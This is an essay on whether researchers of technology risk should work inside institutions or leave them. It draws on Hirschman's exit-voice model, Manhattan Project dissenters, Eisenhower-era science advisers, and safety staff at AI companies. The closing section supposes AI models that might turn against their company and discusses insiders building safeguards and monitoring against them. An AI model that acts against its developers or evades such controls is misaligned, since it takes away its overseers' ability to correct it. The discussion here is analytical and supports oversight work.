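# Whether researchers on technology risks should work inside institutions or leave them

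## What do engagement and exit mean for a researcher?

People who study the dangers of a technology often work for the governments and companies that build it, because the builders have the machines, data and money. Many nuclear physicists did so in the twentieth century, and many specialists in the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) do today. A researcher who concludes that her employer is handling the danger badly can try engagement, which means changing an institution by working in it, for it or with it, or she can choose exit, which means ending her work for it. People disagree about which course does more good, and about whether the choice determines how influential and independent her research will be.

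Suppose a researcher tests new models for dangerous behaviour at a frontier AI company, one that trains the most capable AI systems of its time. Management wants to release the next model in eight weeks, but she thinks proper testing would take five months. She can stay and argue against the date in meetings and memos, or stay and say publicly that the schedule is unsafe. She can move to a rival she considers more careful, or to an outside evaluator or government institute that tests several companies' models. She can also found her own research organisation, or leave the field for other work.

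"Stay or leave" describes that list poorly. If she moves to the rival, she has left one company but still works for the industry. If she founds an evaluation group and her old employer hires it to test the next model, she is working with the company again, though not as an employee. She could even return as an embedded evaluator, an outside examiner who works inside a company with nearly the same access as staff. The positions lie on a scale from private argument to no dealings with the industry, and a job title is an unreliable guide to where someone stands on it. For example, a staff researcher whose contract lets her publish what she likes is in some ways further from the company than an outside tester whose contract gives the company a veto.

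### Access, influence and independence

Moving along this scale affects what a researcher can see, change and say, and may expand one of these while limiting another.

Access means being able to see unpublished systems, data, plans and decisions. Once a researcher leaves a company, she can no longer query its unreleased models or read its launch plans. What she learned there stays useful for a while but becomes outdated as the company replaces its models.

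A researcher has influence when an institution or government acts differently than it would have without her. If she writes a memo asking for a longer test, and management extends the test because a new data centre is late, she has had no influence. She has also had none if forty people read the memo and nobody acts on it. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so most claims to influence are partly guesses, whether the researcher stayed or left.

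Independence is the freedom to choose questions, reach unwelcome findings and publish them without anyone else's consent. A researcher can have only part of it, since many employers would let her choose her questions but still want to approve the paper.

Researchers' access, influence and independence vary a good deal from case to case. Insiders sometimes do give up independence for access and influence, and outsiders sometimes make the opposite trade, as is commonly assumed. But an insider may have access to an unreleased model and no say over its release, while someone with no access may write the report that a legislator turns into a law. An independent body is an organisation that studies a technology and belongs neither to those who build it nor to the state agency that promotes it. Because this definition covers ownership but not funding, such a body may still depend on a single donor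 who has firm views about which questions are worth asking.

### Hirschman's model

The standard way of thinking about the choice comes from the economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Hirschman began with organisations in decline, such as a firm whose product gets worse, a school whose teaching does, or a party that drifts away from the people who joined it. Customers and members who notice can leave, which he called exit, or use voice, his word for any attempt to change an organisation by complaint, argument or protest. In a later dictionary entry, *Exit and voice*, Hirschman (2008) described the contrast as one between withdrawing from an unsatisfactory relationship and trying to improve it through communication.

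Exit is the mechanism economists emphasize. Buyers switch to another seller without explanation, and the manager learns from falling sales that something is wrong. Voice, the political mechanism, is noisier and takes more effort, but it conveys more information because people who complain usually say what is wrong. A researcher who resigns without giving a reason shows management that she was unhappy, but in a memo she would have said which test they had cut short.

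Why should anyone in charge pay attention to the memo? Part of Hirschman's answer was that the writer might leave. The political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder later turned this idea into a small game between a citizen and a government, and it works just as well with the researcher and her company. The company has done something that costs her one unit of value and gains the company one, say by cutting the testing period. She has three moves:

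- She leaves. She gets E, the value of her best alternative, and the company keeps its unit.
- She puts up with it. She gets 0, and the company keeps its unit plus L, the value that it places on keeping her.
- She protests, at a cost of c. If the company gives way, she ends up with 1 − c and the company with L. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving (E − c for her, 1 for the company) and staying (−c for her, 1 + L for the company).

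We can solve the game by starting with the last move. After a failed protest, she leaves if E is above zero. A company that expects this gives way only if L is greater than 1, meaning that her staying is worth more to it than the gain from the shorter test. If E is below zero, she will stay whatever happens, so the company does best by ignoring her. Protest therefore succeeds only when she has somewhere to go and the company needs her. L will be small if the company can hire someone equally good next month.

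She will also protest only if winning is worth more to her than leaving, after subtracting the cost of protest, so 1 − c must exceed E. Suppose that cost is 0.2 and the company values her highly. If she has an outside offer worth 0.3, she protests and wins. If her best alternative is worth −0.1, she keeps quiet because she knows the company would not believe a threat to leave. If she has an offer worth 0.9, she leaves without making the argument that the company would have accepted.

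If both sides in the game know all these numbers, a company that needs the researcher and knows she can leave will not cut the testing period in the first place. She then protests openly only when one side has misjudged, either because the company did not realise she had an offer or because she overrated how much it needed her. The number of public quarrels is therefore a bad measure of insiders' influence, since the most influential may have none. However, someone who has stayed for years and changed nothing could use the same argument to claim influence.

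The game leaves out part of the book's argument. Hirschman thought that people with nowhere else to go could have more influence, because they have every reason to make themselves a nuisance. In the game they have no power, because only leaving can hurt the company. But a real team that cannot easily quit can still refuse to sign off on a test report.

### What easy exit does to those who remain

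The offer worth 0.9 is a small example of Hirschman's most uncomfortable point. He described a publicly funded school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about quality, and who mind the fees least, move their children to private schools. They are also the parents who could have told the head teacher what was going wrong. The school loses pupils, but its budget does not depend on enrolment, and the remaining families either notice less or cannot afford to leave, so it can stay bad for a long time. Hirschman suggested that for goods of this kind a tight monopoly might be better than competition, because the demanding parents would have to stay and would keep complaining. That would help the school, though perhaps not their children.

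A safety team could decay in the same way. The people who object most to shortened tests and can easily find other jobs would leave first. Management could replace them, and the company's accounts might show no change, because customers rarely know who tested the product. Hirschman also noted that those in power can encourage this process. Latin American rulers had long welcomed their opponents' exile, and he wrote that the region's generous right of asylum could almost count as a "conspiracy in restraint of voice".

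Hirschman uses "loyalty" to mean the attachment that makes a member slower to exit. In his model, loyalty is useful because it keeps the most troubled members in place long enough to try voice. He expected it to be stronger where joining had been hard, as with a post that a researcher fought to get. He also saw that loyalty can keep people in place long after voice has failed.

In a 1974 preface quoted by Heins (2020), Hirschman traced his book to his own emigration from Germany after Hitler took power. He wrote that most young Jews emigrated, leaving behind a badly weakened community. He added that effective voice was by then impossible both for those who stayed and for those who left. He thought guilt about leaving was intellectually absurd, but said the book's true origin might still be "a carefully repressed sense of guilt". People who leave an organisation, or the colleagues they leave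 there, can likewise feel strongly that the departure was desertion, even when it did not reduce anyone's chance of being heard.

### The revision of 1993

In the 1970 model, people protest less when it is easier to leave, and every dissident who goes abroad is one fewer on the streets at home. But when the communist German Democratic Republic (GDR) collapsed in the autumn of 1989, citizens fled to West Germany in large numbers while growing crowds demonstrated in the main cities. Detlef Pollack, a sociologist of religion in Leipzig who had watched the events up close, pointed out in 1990 that they contradicted the model insofar as it treated exit and voice as working against each other.

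Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, accepted the point and called Pollack's articles the most stimulating response to his book. In the GDR, exit and voice had worked together to bring down the regime. Seeing so many people leave drove others, who wanted to stay, to demand change in the streets.

The slogans of the time show both impulses. Some demonstrators shouted "Wir wollen raus" (we want out), others "Wir bleiben hier" (we're staying here). Activists whom Hirschman interviewed in Leipzig in 1992 told him the second slogan could mean that they were staying although they did not like it, or that the authorities would not get rid of them. He also found that both slogans had a more literal use. Demonstrators surrounded by police shouted "we want out" when they wanted to get past the police, and in Dresden "we're staying here" may have begun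 in a similarly literal way.

The blog Six Foot Turkey (2021) says the two slogans often came from the same dissenters at the same rallies. That may be true of some evenings, but Hirschman cites a newspaper report from Leipzig, dated 9 September 1989, whose headline describes the leavers and the stayers marching separately. His revised argument requires only that some people's departures rouse others, so the two groups can be separate.

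Hirschman held in *Self Subversion*, a survey of his own work, that revisions like this one show where the original relation fails to hold, without refuting the earlier findings. That leaves the question of when exit strengthens voice and when it weakens it, which others have taken up. For example, Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, developed a general theory of how exit and voice affect collective action.

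The GDR was an unusual case. Its citizens had a larger, richer and democratic German state next door, and their own state could survive only by keeping them in. Mass departure was therefore visible to everyone and threatened the regime's existence. Few employers are in that position. By analogy, researchers might embolden colleagues who stay if they leave together, say why, and are hard to replace. When they leave one at a time, with a friendly farewell message, the older model in which more exit means less voice seems the better guide.

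### Where the model fits researchers badly

Hirschman built the model for customers and members of organisations, and an employee's position differs from both. A customer who is tired of a brand can be sure of escaping it, but not of improving it by complaining. An employee knows what staying will be like, but leaving is risky and expensive. Her manager also has power over her that no shopkeeper has over a customer, and may take criticism for disloyalty. In Hirschman's scheme loyal members speak up, but loyal employees sometimes stay silent. Scholars of employment have added a further response, neglect, in which people stay but put less into the job. In a team that checks a dangerous system for faults, neglect could be worse than resignation.

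Speaking up also raises a collective action problem. A researcher who objects in a meeting bears the whole burden of objecting, while everyone who wanted a longer test shares the benefit, so each has a reason to wait for someone else to object first.

The model also starts from decline and assumes that managers will want to reverse it once they know about it. According to *Listen Closely*, a Public Books essay on the book at fifty, Hirschman wrote in an optimistic period and assumed that firms and governments would heed what they heard. The managers in the example would not recognise what the researcher reports as a decline. By their measures the company may be doing very well, with better models arriving sooner, but she objects to that speed. They can understand her memo fully and still disagree with her about what the company is for, so it is not obvious that more voice would help.

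A researcher who resigns because she thinks a technology endangers the public is still exposed to any harm it does, whereas a parent who moves a child to a private school escapes most or all of the bad teaching. Hirschman discussed a version of this problem in his pages on public goods, where a person who leaves an organisation goes on living with what it produces, and the real choice is between speaking from inside and speaking from outside. In the terms of the game, the researcher cannot gain safety from the technology by leaving, only other things such as a salary elsewhere, a quieter conscience or a better position from which to go on arguing.

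This makes her destination matter far more than that of a customer who switches sellers. She may speed up the technology that worried her if she joins a rival company, or examine her old company if she joins a government institute.

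## What happened to scientists who disagreed with the governments they worked for?

Physicists who built weapons for governments had the same options as the researcher with the shortened test schedule, but under harsher rules. Resigning did not free them to speak, because a government can classify what they write and prosecute them for revealing what they know.

### Rotblat's departure from Los Alamos

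Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had worked in Liverpool, came to Los Alamos early in 1944 with a British team under James Chadwick. Los Alamos was the New Mexico laboratory where the Manhattan Project, the US Army's secret programme, designed the atomic bomb. He left before the end of that year but did not explain why in public until four decades later, in *Leaving the bomb project* (Rotblat, 1985).

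Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. He recalled that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. The Soviets were allies at the time, and thousands of them were dying every day on the Eastern Front. Towards the end of the year, Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to go home.

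Chadwick took Rotblat's request to leave to the chief of intelligence at Los Alamos, who showed him a thick file of allegations that Rotblat planned to return to England, fly to Soviet-held Poland and parachute in with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had in fact been meeting someone in Santa Fe, with Chadwick's permission but against a security rule. The agents had padded their reports with dated conversations that Rotblat could easily show were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife in Poland, and he sailed on Christmas Eve. A box with all his research notes and letters disappeared from the train between Washington and New York.

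Rotblat's departure from the Manhattan Project had no visible effect on it. The people who fled the GDR emboldened those who stayed because everyone could see them go and guess why. But Rotblat's colleagues heard only that he was leaving because of his wife, since the Army kept his real reason secret.

Rotblat talked with other scientists, both at the time and long afterward, about why they had stayed once Germany was no longer competing to build a bomb. The most common reason they gave was that they wanted to see whether the calculations were right, and would debate the bomb's use after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He considered all these scientists a minority with a social conscience, and thought most of his colleagues were content to let someone else decide.

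Rotblat's story is more complicated than later retellings suggest. Rotblat himself warned that he had left out personal matters, and that this did not make them unimportant. Wellerstein (2012), in *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)*, reports biographer Andrew Brown's argument that the British delegation pushed Rotblat out. French scientists attached to the project in Canada wanted to go home and see their former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a known Communist. This alarmed Groves, and in the quarrel that followed it suited Chadwick to remove everyone who was not British from his delegation, including Rotblat, who had kept his Polish citizenship.

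Stan Norris also pointed out, in a comment under Wellerstein's post, that Rotblat stayed for about eight months after the dinner that had shocked him. Rotblat explained to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, that he saw early on that a German bomb was unlikely but could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013), an article in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, reports that his papers are inconsistent with parts of his account. Wellerstein does not doubt Rotblat's convictions, and there is no need to. But if Brown is right, the best-known resignation in the history of nuclear weapons was partly a removal, which makes it weak evidence of what happens to scientists who resign on principle.

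Rotblat switched to medical physics and spent the rest of his academic career at a medical college and hospital. He helped to found Britain's Atomic Scientists Association, took an exhibition about nuclear energy round the country by train, and worked with Bertrand Russell on what became the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss disarmament. He received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. His break with weapons was gradual, since according to Brown he continued for some years to teach nuclear physics to people he knew would work on the British bomb. Any influence he had on governments came from his second career, long after he had lost his access.

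### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

Other scientists stayed and objected, most of them at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. On 2 June 1945 its senior physicist, Arthur Compton, briefed the staff on the findings of the Interim Committee, which the Secretary of War had set up to advise President Truman on the bomb. Nine days later a seven-member committee led by the physicist James Franck finished a reply.

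Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report*, argued that the United States could not keep its lead by secrecy, because scientists elsewhere already understood the basic physics, or by buying up uranium, because the Soviet Union was bound to have some. They expected other nations to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They then asked what dropping the bomb on Japan without warning would do, and considered two possible futures:

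- If countries could agree to control nuclear weapons, a surprise attack would destroy the trust that the agreement needed.
- If they could not agree, the attack would start an arms race at once, when the United States would gain by delaying it for five or six years while it built up a stockpile.

The Franck Report argued that early use of the atomic bomb would probably be a mistake. It proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It did not rule out using the bomb on Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

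A panel of four scientists who advised the Interim Committee, among them Compton and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, rejected the idea. They wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The censors also inked out one sentence of the report and changed "a million times" to "a thousand" where it compared the bomb's power with that of a rocket bomb. The report's forecast was good, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in 1949.

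Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had already tried another route. He was the Hungarian-born physicist who had drafted the letter Albert Einstein sent in 1939 to urge the US government to build the bomb. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016), he took a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, in the spring of 1945, but Byrnes refused to pass it to Truman. In July, Szilard circulated a petition, which he toned down over several drafts. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Sixty-nine others at the Chicago laboratory signed it with him.

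Szilard wrote in a covering letter to colleagues that "however small the chance" of his petition influencing events, it mattered that many scientists should go on record. He pointed out that Americans blamed ordinary Germans for keeping silent, even though Germans who protested had risked their lives. The scientists, he said, risked only the displeasure of their superiors. If the aim was to put scientists on record, the petition could succeed without changing anything, even though people call it a failure.

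Szilard's petition still had trouble circulating. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project had another laboratory, it spread quickly until the Army stopped it as a security risk. Edward Teller took a copy to Los Alamos but dropped the matter because Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. Szilard's papers also include a counter-petition addressed to the administration of Clinton Laboratories, the Oak Ridge site. Its drafters argued that soldiers risking their lives were entitled to any weapon that could end the war, and claimed, perhaps correctly, to represent most Americans.

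In Chicago, Groves insisted that the petition go through official channels. Szilard gave it to Compton, who passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. Groves held it until August. An assistant to the Secretary of War then filed it as secret, and Truman never saw it. Officials had heard and rejected the Franck committee's case, but they never debated the petition, and nobody can say whether it would have made a difference. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea but thought that the military had decided long before.

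### What the signers paid

Nichols wrote to Szilard that the end of the war had not changed the rules, that the Espionage Act still applied, and that loose talk by people "now or formerly connected with the project" put the nation at risk. Under that wording, a scientist who resigned would have been no freer to talk than one who stayed.

After Hiroshima, the Army agreed that Szilard could stop treating his petition as secret, and he offered the text to the journal *Science*. The Army then changed its mind and asked him to classify the petition again. It defined secret information to include anything that might injure the prestige of a government activity. A caller from the project also told Szilard that he might break his employment contract with the University of Chicago if he published any article about the problems the bomb had raised without first getting approval.

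Szilard wrote to the university's chancellor, Robert Hutchins, about publishing the petition. He said that it contained no technical secrets, and that he would willingly show restraint while the government was negotiating on international control but would not submit to coercion. The petition remained unpublished, and in June 1946 the pacifist A. J. Muste was still trying to get it released. Muste reported that the War Department now seemed to leave the decision to the signers.

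Groves had meanwhile been looking for grounds to act against Szilard. On 4 July 1945, while the petition was still circulating, he wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser to ask what Szilard had said at a meeting in 1943. In the letter, reproduced in *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard, July 4, 1945*, he tried to establish whether Szilard had given away secrets. Nothing came of it, and Szilard's eminence made him difficult to act against.

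The signers of Leo Szilard's 1945 petition on the use of the atomic bomb included junior chemists, research assistants and a technician. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, found two later lists of its signers in the same government file. They mark each person as "Important" or "Not Important" and in many cases give the date the person's employment ended. Dannen concludes that officials drew up the lists to retaliate, which is a reasonable guess, though the lists do not include a stated purpose. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History reports that few signers could continue weapons work after the war. Many could not get security clearance, but others no longer wanted to do such work, so the number who left does not show how many were punished.

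The Atomic Energy Commission, a new civilian agency, took over the project on 1 January 1947. The previous November, Groves had written to its chairman, advising him to consider removing people whose loyalty was in doubt. Groves explained that he had kept them on because the project needed their knowledge. In Hirschman's terms, the employer had tolerated them only while it valued their staying. Wellerstein thinks Groves probably meant Szilard, among others, and perhaps even Compton, who security officers thought signed too many petitions. Groves apparently did not mean Oppenheimer, but the letter came up again at Oppenheimer's security hearing in the 1950s, after he had opposed the official position on the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer's earlier help in rejecting the Franck Report and keeping the petition out of Los Alamos did not protect him.

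### The campaign against the May-Johnson bill

Szilard and his colleagues were much more successful in the autumn of 1945. On 3 October Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have put atomic energy under a commission open to military officers and set severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. *December 1945* (Garisto, 2021) gives the penalties as up to ten years in prison and a $10,000 fine, while the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives five years and $100,000. Scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge also noticed that the commission could use its own security rules to hide its conduct from critics.

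The bill's sponsor in the House, Andrew May, allowed one day of hearings, at which Groves and other supporters spoke. Scientists called this an abuse, went to Washington and demanded more hearings. May agreed, and on 18 October Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified that the bill would drive young people out of the field. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that protests flooded the committee and that some scientists talked of breaking the Army's security rules to force a showdown.

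The scientists were not united at first. Oppenheimer supported the bill and had loyal followers at Los Alamos. Willy Higinbotham wrote from there to Chicago in mid-October that there was "no unanimity of opinion here yet". By the end of the month, scientists at the four main sites had agreed to send representatives to meet senators three times a week. In November they founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, later the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), with a small office and one secretary. According to FAS's *Our History*, it had nearly 2,500 members by 1948. The League of Women Voters, a large trade union federation and the Farm Bureau supported the scientists.

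Truman withdrew his support for the bill before the end of November. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced another bill, which put atomic energy under civilian control, and Truman signed it as the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946.

Truman dropped a bill that he had sent to Congress less than two months earlier, which is the clearest case of the scientists' influence in this episode. They had help, since the Senate had already held up the bill and Truman's assistant John Snyder wrote a critical analysis of it. But May had planned to finish the hearings in a day, and without the protests there would have been much less time for anyone else's doubts to affect the outcome.

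The scientists did not get everything they wanted. Their slogan was "No secret; no defense; world control!", but the Cold War soon ended hopes of world control. The Senate added a committee through which the armed forces could influence atomic policy, and the president could order the commission to deliver weapons to them. A spy scandal in February 1946 led to changes in the secrecy provisions. According to Wellerstein, the liberals who ran the new commission tried several times before 1950 to rewrite the classification rules, but failed.

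The same people who failed in July won in November, although they had become only a little more like outsiders and many still worked at the laboratories. They won because the existence of the bomb was no longer secret, so they could talk about it, and because the decision lay with Congress. Congress holds hearings and has several hundred members to persuade, whereas in July a petition had to pass through one general who disliked its author. The Army also still needed people who understood the bomb, and the newspapers wanted to hear from them. The museum that describes Szilard's petition says he came out of the war without much influence on American nuclear policy, which is hard to reconcile with his part in this campaign.

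### The President's Science Advisory Committee

After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, President Eisenhower gave outside scientists a formal role in the White House through the President's Science Advisory Committee. The committee was meant to give independent advice as a check on government agencies, whose recommendations tended to serve their own interests. Most members kept their university or company posts, so they still had jobs if they left the committee. The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel later examined what happened to the members' advice in a book that is the main account of the committee's disputes.

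*Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) describes the advisers as having great influence at first. The Army wanted to deploy a defence against ballistic missiles, but Eisenhower refused after consulting the committee, which thought the technology inadequate. John Kennedy attacked him for this in the 1960 election campaign. Once Kennedy was president, his own science advisers quickly talked him out of deploying the system too. This is strong evidence of their influence, since he abandoned a campaign promise on their technical advice.

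By 1967 the advisers' position was weaker. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, who opposed deploying an anti-ballistic missile system, brought every former presidential science adviser and every past and present director of defence research to see President Johnson. All but one, the director then in office, told Johnson why they opposed it, but he was not impressed. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and leading senators wanted the system, and Richard Nixon had promised to make it an election issue.

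On 18 September McNamara announced a "light" system aimed at China. In the same speech he cited the scientists by name to explain why a heavier system against the Soviet Union would be futile. He did not mention that all of them except the serving director had opposed the light one too. This made them appear to endorse a system they had advised against, and they could not correct him while they kept their advice confidential. Primack and von Hippel say the scientists lost influence because the United States was by then far ahead in space and strategic weapons, and the president no longer needed scientists as he had after Sputnik.

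Some of the advisers then took their objections to the public. In March 1968 Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin, who had both served on the committee's panels, published the technical case against missile defence in *Scientific American*. A year later Bethe and three other former advisers testified before a Senate subcommittee that even Chinese missiles could get through. The new Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, promised to name independent scientists who disagreed, and his department named eight. The subcommittee invited four, and the three who came supported deployment but did not try to rebut the technical objections.

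The scientists won the technical argument, but Nixon, by now president, announced a renamed version of the system in March 1969. He moved the missile sites away from cities, but Primack and von Hippel attribute that change to suburban residents who did not want nuclear weapons near their homes.

### Garwin and the supersonic transport

Garwin's other dispute was over the supersonic transport, a passenger plane that Kennedy committed the government to developing in 1963. Kennedy named three grounds for stopping the project: unsolved technical problems, poor economics, or a sonic boom the public would not tolerate. Primack and von Hippel show that all three problems had arisen by 1969. Boeing had abandoned its movable wing, and the plane had grown from a planned 350,000 pounds to 750,000. The boom had grown with the weight, and was now expected to add 3.5 pounds per square foot of air pressure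 during acceleration, above the original limit of 2. Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds to "close range thunder or explosion".

Nixon ordered two reviews of the supersonic transport, a government-funded airliner. Panels of officials reported that its sonic boom would be intolerable to a very high percentage of people who heard it. Richard Garwin, a physicist at IBM and a member of the President's Science Advisory Committee, chaired a panel of outside experts that went further and recommended ending the development contracts. Nixon received the reports in the spring of 1969, kept them confidential, and announced in September that the project would go ahead.

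In April 1970 Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, wrote to Congressman Henry Reuss that it would be unfortunate to leave the impression that Garwin's report was "highly critical", and that the report would not be released. Primack and von Hippel believe that he meant to deceive Reuss. An environmental group's director and a Sierra Club representative sued to obtain the report. Garwin, who knew what was in it, bypassed Nixon and testified in Congress against the aircraft while still one of the president's advisers.

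Congress ended the programme in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. It is hard to establish how much Garwin contributed to that decision. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, credits a citizens' movement and the sonic booms themselves. The movement's central figure for several years was William Shurcliff, a physicist who had been a liaison officer to the Manhattan Project. In 1967 he and the biologist John Edsall founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom, which Shurcliff ran from his house in the evenings. The League had some 4,000 members, and more than 100,000 people bought Shurcliff's handbook.

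Shurcliff needed no secret reports. The government had tested public reactions by flying military jets over cities, and he compiled the damages it had paid. They averaged about $600 for every million "man-booms", one man-boom being one person hearing one boom. Primack and von Hippel later worked out what that implied:

- 400 aircraft, each flying 10,000 miles a day at supersonic speed and leaving a boom path 50 miles wide, would cover 200 million square miles a day.
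- At 60 people per square mile, that makes 12 billion man-booms a day, or over 4 trillion a year.
- At $600 per million, the damage comes to roughly $3 billion a year.

The National Bureau of Standards put the rate at $222 per million, which would still give about $1 billion a year, as much as the whole programme had cost. Primack and von Hippel say that Shurcliff, more than anyone else, made supersonic flights over the United States impossible. Garwin had examined the project for the president, which gave him an authority that Shurcliff lacked. This probably helped in Congress, but the public opposition was already large when he spoke.

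Nixon abolished the advisory committee early in 1973 and gave some of its work to the director of the National Science Foundation, whose main business was funding pure science. This may have been revenge for the missile and aircraft disputes, which came first, but the timing does not prove it. The committee had also done quieter work that a president had reason to want. Primack and von Hippel cite its report on the long-term dangers of pesticides as an example of the advisory system at its best.

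Garwin's career did not suffer much. His *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”* lists work he did after the committee ended. In 1982 he campaigned against space weapons with the Union of Concerned Scientists, an independent body founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1969, and in 1991 he convened a conference in Washington on how to put out Kuwait's burning oil wells. If Nixon did close the committee to punish its dissenters, he mainly harmed the scientists who would have served on it next.

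## What can researchers achieve inside a technology company?

Richard Garwin could speak with authority about the supersonic transport because he had examined it for the president. Researchers who join AI companies hope for a similar advantage. They expect to use new models before the public does, learn how the company trains them, build some of the safeguards, and persuade the colleagues who build everything else.

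### Seeing models and plans early

An employee can run experiments on a model that nobody outside the company can use yet, and use the newest models to speed up her own research. She can also find out whether her ideas about safety work in practice. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave this as a main reason for leaving the foundation Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic in late 2025. He had written about advanced AI from a distance for years, and was finishing a series of essays on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He thought his ideas were rather abstract, and wanted to see what it would take to put them into practice and what they had missed. He expected to learn a great deal even if he did not stay.

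Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get* (2026), tried to quantify how useful employees' private information is. Buck Shlegeris, who drafted the post, works at Redwood Research, an independent organization that develops ways to limit the damage an untrustworthy AI system could do. He compared a job at a frontier AI company, with the private information that normally comes with it, to a crystal ball that shows him the future. Judging only by what helps to make AI go well, he estimated that he would value the two equally if the crystal ball showed him everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now.

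Shlegeris did not calculate this figure. He went through three kinds of knowledge and judged how far ahead employees are in each:

- **Safety work.** Employees know much more about how a company trains its models to behave, what goes wrong, and how it prevents misuse. They also learn how their managers react to evidence that a model is misbehaving. Shlegeris thinks this is the most valuable inside knowledge.
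- **Capabilities.** Employees sometimes know early what a new model can do. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, an early model trained to reason at length, secret for about ten months. Shlegeris thinks such long gaps are now rare because competition pushes companies to release quickly.
- **Algorithms.** Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew how best to balance a model's size against its training data before the rival company DeepMind published the rule. Shlegeris could think of few other technical secrets that mattered for safety.

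He then allowed for the limits of what employees know, since they see inside only one company and companies keep some projects from most of their staff. He guessed that being a technical employee closes somewhat more than half the gap in knowledge between an outsider like him and the chief executive.

Shlegeris said he was uncertain and wanted someone to do a proper survey. The median answer from the employees he asked was similar. Some had moderately changed their views about the danger after seeing how their company trains its models, while others said the private information had made little difference.

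The estimate also depends on who makes it. Shlegeris talks to company researchers all the time and sometimes hears what sound like leaks, so someone without those contacts would presumably need a crystal ball that sees further ahead. Because he learns so much from people inside, his figure doesn't measure how little outsiders would know if every safety researcher left.

Even 2.5 months can matter a great deal for a particular decision. The researcher whose managers want to release a model in eight weeks learns about the shortened test in time to object. If she worked elsewhere and heard about it 2.5 months later, customers would already be using the model.

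Shlegeris expects employees' advantage to shrink in the short term, as companies release models sooner. It could grow again if one company used its own AI systems to speed up its research and pulled well ahead. Its lead would let it keep its best models to itself, and its staff might stop gossiping with outsiders. A two-month head start would also cover far more progress than it does now. Meanwhile, companies are selling more finished products, such as coding agents, from which outsiders learn less about the underlying model.

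Laws could limit this secrecy. California's SB 53 already makes companies report to the state's emergency office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Shlegeris thinks he currently knows enough as an outsider to make reasonable decisions, so his argument for being inside is mostly about a later period, when companies may be at their most secretive.

### Ten concerned employees in a careless company

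Information is of limited use to a researcher who cannot act on it. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Shlegeris considered how much ten employees could do if they took seriously the possibility that their company's AI models might turn against it. In this scenario, the company is in a great hurry, and its leaders talk about the dangers of AI but do not take that possibility seriously.

He assumed the company works like many start-ups, where people who want to do something can often just do it. The ten could collect evidence of danger, build safeguards, or study how to make a future model trustworthy. But they have very little political capital, so leaving them alone has to be easier for the company than firing them.

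The ten researchers inside the company must build safeguards that need few resources and hardly affect anyone else's work, because another team will get a safeguard removed if it slows them down. The ten can still run something complicated if nobody else has to deal with it. Researchers outside the company can help by designing safeguards that meet these conditions, and they will probably far outnumber the ten.

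Shlegeris concluded that ten such people are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk from that company. He usually advises people against leaving a company that has very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He thinks one more person adds much less to the safeguards at Anthropic, where many others would try to put reasonable ones in place.

If he is right, safety researchers may be going to the wrong companies. Carlsmith acknowledged that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent and that he was adding to the problem by joining. He went because he thought the particular job there suited him better than any job elsewhere. Other researchers probably reason the same way, and working among people who share their worries is more pleasant. As a result, the most careless companies have the fewest people trying to restrain them.

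The argument is a thought experiment, and readers of the post challenged most of its assumptions. One of them, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful safeguard affects someone else's work. Large software systems are complicated, and even finding out how another team's part works means bothering that team. He made one exception, for checking records of what the company's models had already done. Shlegeris replied that Google's systems are more complicated than most.

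They also disagreed about computing power, which the ten would need for experiments and monitoring. Ten people among a thousand researchers might expect 1% of it. Shlegeris had assumed 3%, because a colleague argued that much of their work would look reasonable to managers for other reasons. The critic guessed 0.3%, because he or she expected the company to value their work less than its other researchers' work.

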